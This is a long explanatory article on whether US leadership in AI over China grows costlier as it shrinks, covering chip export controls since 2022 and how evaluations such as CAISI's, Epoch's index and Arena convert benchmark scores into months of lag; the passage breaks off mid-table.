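# Does US leadership in AI cost more to sustain as the lead over China shrinks?

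## What is the American lead in AI, and how has Washington tried to keep it?

The American lead in artificial intelligence is the time between the first US model reaching a given level of ability and the first Chinese model matching it. American companies have had the most capable models since 2023, and by most estimates China's best models have lagged theirs by about four to fourteen months. Successive US governments have treated the lead as a matter of national security. They have tried to keep it by moving faster at home and by limiting what China can buy, above all the chips that AI runs on. Both methods have costs, and it is not obvious whether they rise or fall as the lead shrinks.

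### Models, chips and licences

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a year or two later it is an ordinary one. Developers train a model with software that works through enormous quantities of text and other data, makes predictions, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that the next predictions are slightly more accurate. Training a frontier model takes so much arithmetic that companies run thousands of specialised chips side by side for weeks or months. The processing power used to train a model and then serve it to users is called compute.

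An AI model's ability depends on methods as well as compute, because better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A country short of chips can therefore partly catch up by using better methods or imitating existing models.

Few companies can supply the hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips sold on the open market, and AMD is a smaller American rival. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of these chips. It uses machines from ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market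 for this memory.

This concentration gives export controls their force. An export control is a legal limit on selling or transferring a technology to named countries, firms or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) traces its authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the government to list controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments. The Act also covers resale from one foreign country to another. "Foreign direct product" rules extend the controls to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, so US regulations can bind a factory in Taiwan.

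A licence requirement can still allow sales, depending largely on how officials review the applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while "case-by-case review" means they weigh each sale. Several of the sharpest changes in US policy have moved one class of chip from one type of review to the other.

Export controls on chips affect AI indirectly, by limiting the computing power available to developers. What a developer can train also depends on its methods, so a given advantage in chips does not translate into a lead of a fixed number of months in models.

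### From a couple of generations to dominance

For years, US technology controls followed what Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. On 16 September 2022, he said this approach no longer fitted the times and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

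Sullivan's examples were advanced logic and memory chips, not AI models, and ChatGPT was still two months from release. Chip generations have tended to arrive about two years apart, so a lead of a couple of generations meant something like four years, far longer than any lead in AI models that anyone has measured since. Export controls were only one part of the strategy. He listed them after domestic investment and the recruitment of foreign scientists, and before alliances.

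The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, changed Washington's approach again. It opens, as Asia Times quotes it, by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, and adds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) reported that one technology advocate thought the plan critical to outpacing China, while a critic called it a "Silicon Valley wishlist". If success means that most of the world builds on American chips and models, as the word "ecosystem" suggests, then selling abroad can serve the aim, whereas a policy of staying as far ahead as possible treats a sale to a rival as a loss.

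Washington applied that reasoning to chip sales to China within six months. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rule on Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule still refers to maintaining technological superiority, but BIS officials wrote that its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken literally, this is a promise to stay ahead by an unspecified margin, a much weaker promise than Sullivan's.

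These differences affect cost. A government that wants a fixed lead can stop adding measures once it has that lead, while one that wants the largest possible lead will always find another measure that might add a month. Under the ecosystem aim, the lead in months is only one of several goals, and may be worth weighing against market share.

### The chip rules since 2022

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, on 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept most of the processing speed.

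A year later BIS closed that route with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test dropped the data-exchange limit and used total processing performance (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved) and performance per unit of chip area. A companion rule covered more types of chipmaking equipment and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, extended the equipment licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The 2023 rules also required licences for chips sent to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Later changes left some doubt about whether that requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend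 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. It was slow at processing but had plenty of memory.

In December 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule to limit China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's abstract of the rule lists new controls on manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and new foreign direct product rules meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

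The most ambitious measure came in the administration's last week. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. It also controlled the weights of some closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reports that the Trump administration began to rescind the rule two days before that date. BIS said only that it would not enforce the rule, which remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, although accounts often date its end to the May announcement.

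US policy on the H20 was even less settled. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. In August the administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, this time for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. The rule that followed, effective 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a performance score below 21,000 and fall under a matching limit on memory bandwidth. Shipments of a product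 to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips over a network.

Washington tightened its policy again in autumn 2026. Since 19 November, a rule has required licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same document formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So in early December 2026, a Chinese company might get a licence to import H200-class chips, but it could expect to be refused anything better and could no longer count on renting better chips abroad.

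Congress may write part of this into law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export control measures and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before licensing weaker chips, that the exports would not undermine American supply, according to a summary by its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act, as first introduced in 2025, would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. A year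 earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied for a similar measure to be left out of the annual defence bill.

### Four kinds of cost

The most visible cost is the money spent to move faster. It includes private spending on data centres and researchers, and public subsidies such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. Sullivan noted that this was more than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. Only part of this spending counts as a cost of staying ahead of China, because it usually brings other benefits too, such as the revenue a data centre earns.

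Lost sales and research are harder to see. When BIS refuses a licence, an American company loses the revenue from the sale and perhaps some of the research it would have paid for. The loss depends on what the customer would have bought and whether the company can sell the same chip to someone else.

Enforcement and retaliation also add to the cost of export controls. BIS expected its January 2026 rule to bring only about a hundred more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling, but enforcement also requires laboratory tests, checks on customers and criminal investigations. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China, which Megaspeed denies. Retaliation can cost more than enforcement, because China can choose its targets. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to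 companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China restricted exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the United States in effect gave up its new control to regain access to magnets. Both governments suspended their measures, the American one for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes.

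Trying to keep the lead can also reduce the time spent on testing and safety. A developer with a rival close behind may release a model sooner after finishing it, or skip checks it would otherwise have made. This loss doesn't appear in any budget, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who made the decision.

### What "costs more" could mean

The claim that a shorter lead is more expensive can mean several things. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States spends $100 billion a year, counting all four costs, to hold a ten-month lead, which then shrinks to five months. If holding the five-month lead takes $150 billion a year, the total cost has risen. If it takes $60 billion, the total has fallen, but the cost per month of lead has risen from $10 billion to $12 billion. Even if the cost per month stays the same, the lead could be worth less per dollar because five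 months may be too short for its intended purpose, such as testing a dangerous model before a rival has one like it.

A government considering a new rule needs to know what one more month of lead would cost, and none of these figures measures that. The returns on an export control are the months of lead it adds or preserves, relative to its costs. Those returns could be falling while the total cost stays flat.

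Any of several causes could produce the same drop in the American lead from ten months to five, and each would call for spending the money differently. If developers in both countries advance twice as fast, the follower covers the same distance in half the time, so the lead falls to five months without China having gained any ground in ability. If American technology is leaking through smuggled chips, stolen secrets or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), part of every dollar spent on American research also helps China advance, and protecting the technology may be a better use of money than more research. If China's own chips and methods are improving, controls on American products withhold less than they did, because China can make comparable products or get them elsewhere, which trade lawyers call foreign availability.

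## How are test scores turned into months of lead?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. It gives each model a score, and researchers have to convert these scores into months of lead. Most of them test many American and Chinese models and give each one a single score for overall ability. They then take the best Chinese score on a given date, find the first American model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two models' releases.

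Suppose the best Chinese model scores 70 in June, when the best American model scores 85. If an American model first reached 70 the previous November, the lag is seven months. The American score of 85 affects only the capability gap, which is the difference between the two scores on the same day, here 15 points.

A look-back figure describes a level of ability that American companies have already passed. Estimating how long China will take to reach the current American level requires a forecast. The analyst scaling01 (2026) made both kinds of estimate in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 was four to five months behind by the look-back measure, but scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about nine to eleven months after its announcement in April. Anyone planning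 how to use the lead needs the forecast, but most published estimates are look-back figures.

### One score for each model

The hard part is producing a single score. Models don't all take the same tests, and 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, handles this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The fullest account is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The probability that model i solves task j is

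pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability of success. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the record of successes and failures. A task's estimated difficulty is high when only strong models solve it, and solving such tasks raises a model's estimated ability.

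The formula gives each AI model a single ability figure, so it assumes that one model's advantage over another is the same on every task. A model with twice another's odds of solving an easy mathematics problem would also have twice its odds on a hard hacking task. In practice, the advantage varies between kinds of task. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind. In a separate calculation for cyber tasks alone, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it four months behind.

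The overall score therefore depends on how much each subject counts. In its spring 2026 evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Of the nine benchmarks reported, three were in mathematics and one was in abstract reasoning, yet the two domains counted the same. Equal weights are easy to defend, but a government worried mainly about cyberattacks might reasonably give cyber more weight.

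Two of the nine benchmarks were closed to the public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train their models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking CAISI's marking.

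CAISI also works for a government with a stake in the result. NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in a September 2025 press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". The release compared the shares of tasks that each country's best model solved, but gave no figure for the lead in months. For the 2026 evaluation, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

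### DeepSeek V4 Pro, fourteen times and eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and estimated abilities from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It reported the results on a scale where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800.

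The capability gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was thus 460 points, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any single task should be about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model (10 to the power of 460/400). GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time, and about 60% of the time where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time. The ratio is usually smaller over a whole benchmark, because the results include tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can. On CAISI's set of hacking challenges, for instance, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, a ratio in odds of about five.

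CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, so it put the lag at about eight months. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive record-setting models, and the two lines were roughly eight months apart too.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results gave a different answer. CAISI noted that they showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper estimated a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

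Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which is private, it measured 44% and 60%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, but the gap could also be wider on PortBench because it is a different kind of task.

### How Epoch AI builds its index and counts the days

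The research group Epoch AI maintains the other widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks, and a model doesn't need results on most of them to be included. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper written with researchers from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and has models ranked by the index, but Epoch owns the index.

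Like CAISI, Epoch uses item response theory, but it works from each model's total score on a benchmark and not from individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

expected score = σ(α_b × [C_m − D_b]).

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term, α, is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and the steeper ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but it is useless for models far above or below its difficulty.

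Epoch uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all these quantities at once, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since scores near the extremes provide little information. The calculation does not use release dates, countries or computing power. Epoch chooses which benchmarks to include but does not set the weights by hand.

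The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. It also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores change. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in a table that runs to December 2025 and 146.5 in one that runs to August 2026. Between the two tables, it went from more than two points behind OpenAI's o3 to about half a point behind.

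A half-point difference in score can change the measured lag because of how Epoch AI calculates it. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treats models within one point as equal. The lag is therefore counted from when an American model moved more than a point above the Chinese score, which can be well after an American model first reached that score. Epoch found an average lag of seven months with this method.

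The table uses DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example of how much the rule matters. It gives the results of three versions of the rule, applied to the scores in Epoch AI's later table, as of 24 April 2026.

| What is compared | Clock starts with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.24), no tolerance | GPT-5 (150.00), 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, one-point tolerance | GPT-5 Pro (150.29), 7 October 2025 | 6.5 months |
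| Best Chinese model that day, Kimi K2.6 (151.00), one-point tolerance | Gemini 3 Pro (153.06), 18 November 2025 | 5.2 months |

The first row agrees with CAISI's eight months. The last row uses Epoch's own rule, which gives a lag more than three months shorter from the same scores. The middle row counts the lag from GPT-5 Pro only because that model scored 1.05 points higher than DeepSeek's. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, the lag in the middle row would also have been 5.2 months.

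Counting by the day also makes the lag jump, because it grows by a day every day until a strong new Chinese model cuts it at once. By Epoch's rule, the lag was 7.1 months on 15 July 2026. It fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The lag therefore looks unusually high the day before such a release and unusually low on the day itself.

### Why 2.7% is not a measure of the lead

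The best-known figure for the gap between the two countries is a percentage, not a number of months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the American advantage at 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

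Arena's scores resemble Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If it is d points, the probability that voters prefer the higher-rated model is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For 39 points that comes to about 56%. Voters would choose the American model's answer about 56 times in a hundred, leaving ties aside.

The 2.7% can't be interpreted that way, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena took 1,000 points off every model, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the American advantage would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the advantage would be 1.6%, though voters' preferences would be the same in every case. The percentage also depends on which score one divides by. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by the higher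 score gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower gives 3.4%.

A small percentage can also represent a large difference. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, which implies that voters preferred GPT-4 about 73% of the time. Stanford HAI reports that lead as 15.2%, so the fact that the American advantage over China has stayed in single digits is weak evidence that it is small.

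The 56% suggests that people asking everyday questions would often be about as happy with the best Chinese model as with the best American one, which matters for market share. It is much weaker evidence about difficult tasks such as hacking or long software projects, where CAISI found wide gaps. The ranking may also reflect training on data from Arena-style contests. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), which found that extra data of this kind improved models' results on tests derived from Arena.

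### Where the errors come from

Researchers date models by their release because they seldom know when a developer finished them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, as scaling01 points out. Such delays cancel out if American and Chinese companies wait equally long, but they make the lag look too short if American companies wait longer. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add another month, but this is a guess.

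Unreleased models also make the lead harder to measure. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only publicly released models, while its July assessment of GLM-5.2 includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. When an American company keeps a stronger model internal, the true capability gap widens immediately, but the usual look-back figure doesn't change until a Chinese model gets close to that model.

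Some benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer show which model is better. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% against 73.5% for GPT-5. By the following spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, which left GPT-5.5 little room to score higher. A plain average of such scores makes the two countries look closer. Item response theory is less affected, because tasks that every model solves have little influence on its estimates, but those estimates then rest on less evidence.

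Leaked questions and deliberate tuning also inflate scores. A model that saw a test's questions during training may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, this would make China's measured lag too short. Critics also accused the American company Meta of training Llama 4 on test data, which Meta disputed. Scores also depend on how the tester phrases the questions. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

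The choice of index can matter more than any of these. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind US models on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives much of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. On a preliminary ECI score, the same model was about five months behind the nearest American one. Using a trend line through many models instead raised that second figure to six months. Trend lines reduce the effect of when individual models happen to be released, but they are slow to reflect a real change in the trend.

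Published margins of error cover only part of this uncertainty. CAISI's 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro was plus or minus 28 points. The best American score rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress at that rate. The ECI is less precise. Its 90% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which corresponds to a lag of about ten months at the low end and five at the high end if the American scores are held fixed, with no tolerance. The interval is wider still when a model has been tested on few benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. These intervals don't cover the choice of benchmarks, which accounts for most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates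 of DeepSeek's lag.

### How the gap can widen while the lead shrinks

The capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. The capability gap can therefore grow even if the lead halves, since a follower twelve months behind at the slower rate trails by 6 points, while one six months behind at the faster rate trails by 7.

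On Epoch's scores, a larger gap in points can be a shorter lead in months. DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released on 7 May 2024, was 3.0 points behind the best American model, or almost 14 months by Epoch's rule. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 5.2 points behind but only 4.4 months.

The 2024 lag is very sensitive to small differences in score, however, because the best American score barely rose in the year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. On 7 June 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scored less than a point more than DeepSeek-V2. That was enough to count as equal to GPT-4, so the lag fell from almost 15 months to just over three. The scores of all these early models are also uncertain by several points. The two dates show that the gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions, but they are poor evidence of a trend.

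Comparing the lead in months with the lead in points helps to identify why it is shrinking. If the lead falls in months but holds steady or grows in points, the likelier explanation is that progress has sped up overall. If both fall, China is catching up. This comparison works only if a point represents the same amount of progress at 125 as at 155, which is an assumption of the ECI and hard to check. Even then, the scores don't show whether China narrowed the gap with its own methods and chips or with American technology.

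## Is the gap closing, and why do the measures disagree?

The American lead, measured in months, was probably shorter in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI found that China's best models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months. No broad index has ranked a Chinese model first, but measures differ on how much of the lead is left, and on some private tests it appears to have grown.

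Many of the recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. They measure the American lead only indirectly, but the gap between open and closed models has been similar to the gap between Chinese and American models since mid-2024. This is because the best open-weight models have usually been Chinese, and China's closed models have not been much better. For example, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored slightly lower on the ECI than an open-weight model Alibaba had released two months earlier. American companies also publish open-weight models, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best of them on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

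Two of the sources in the table cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can finish, using data from the research group METR.

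| Date | Source | What is compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, Progress Index | 4.3 months (130 days) |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 months on average |
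| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3, Progress Index | 3.1 months (95 days) |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models, task length | 4.4 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 2.1 months (64 days) |
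| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 3.1 months (93 days) |

### Fewer months, but not fewer points

Raschka's figures come closest to a consistent series. He used the Progress Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to track models over time on a single scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from the first closed model with at least the same score to the day the weights became public. For the three Chinese models in the table, this lag fell from 130 days to 95 and then to 64.

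Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and the lag depends on the date it is counted from. It is 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro. The lag rose from 64 to 93 days by early December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. An open-weight model had also come this close before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, but six months later DeepSeek-R1 was almost twice as far behind.

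AISI also found that the gap had narrowed, from 6–10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months for two released in 2026. Barry's later figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has widened again.

Extending such trends into the future is risky. In *Prediction*, published in June 2026, Dborin extended the trend in the shrinking gaps on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. Dborin, who works at the AI company Doubleword, also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and found it flat at just under five months, which was closer to Raschka's count.

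According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can finish has doubled every 3.9 months, against every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. If the task length for closed models doubled every 4.5 months instead, catching up would take almost two years.

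The gap looks larger in points than in months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average, but eight points behind on the ECI. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. The best closed models must recently have gained about two points a month for an eight-point gap to equal a four-month lag, compared with an average of little more than one since September 2024.

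An earlier edition of the comparison put the gap at three months and seven points, but those points aren't directly comparable with later ones. At the time, Epoch AI equated seven points with the improvement from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, and a later table puts that same improvement at less than three points.

Faster progress overall explains the short lag in the first half of 2026 better than China catching up does. Chinese developers still had to speed up to stay four months behind the US as it sped up, whether they relied on their own methods or on American ones.

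### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

They had some grounds for this. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main measure, the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A reader could conclude from the same list that China had overtaken a leading American model or that it still trailed the best one on most tests.

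A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published joint tests of K3's hacking ability. In one, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

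The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

The testers called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 allowed them to run only a small selection of tests. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison covers what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The simulated network had no defenders, which would make every model look more capable. These limitations don't explain a difference as large as that between 0 and 20.

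The tests don't show how far K3 lags in time, but CAISI's earlier results suggest a minimum of almost three months. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. GPT-5.5, released in April, almost three months before K3, scored 41% when CAISI ran the same benchmark for its GLM-5.2 report. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 57%.

K3 was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight hacking model a month earlier, which reached only step 11 on the simulated network. Distillation may partly explain why K3 is weak in advanced attacks despite its strong general scores. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks requests for help with such attacks, so a developer copying its models' answers would collect few examples of them.

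### How Kimi K3.1 Pro lost nine points in four days

On 23 October, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had scored so close to the frontier before. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, wrote that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, K3.1 Pro trailed the index leader by 12 points.

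No new American model had taken the lead in those four days. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, which dropped three benchmarks, added two and upgraded three more. The same models' scores changed as follows.

| Model | 23 October (version 4.3) | 27 October (version 5) |
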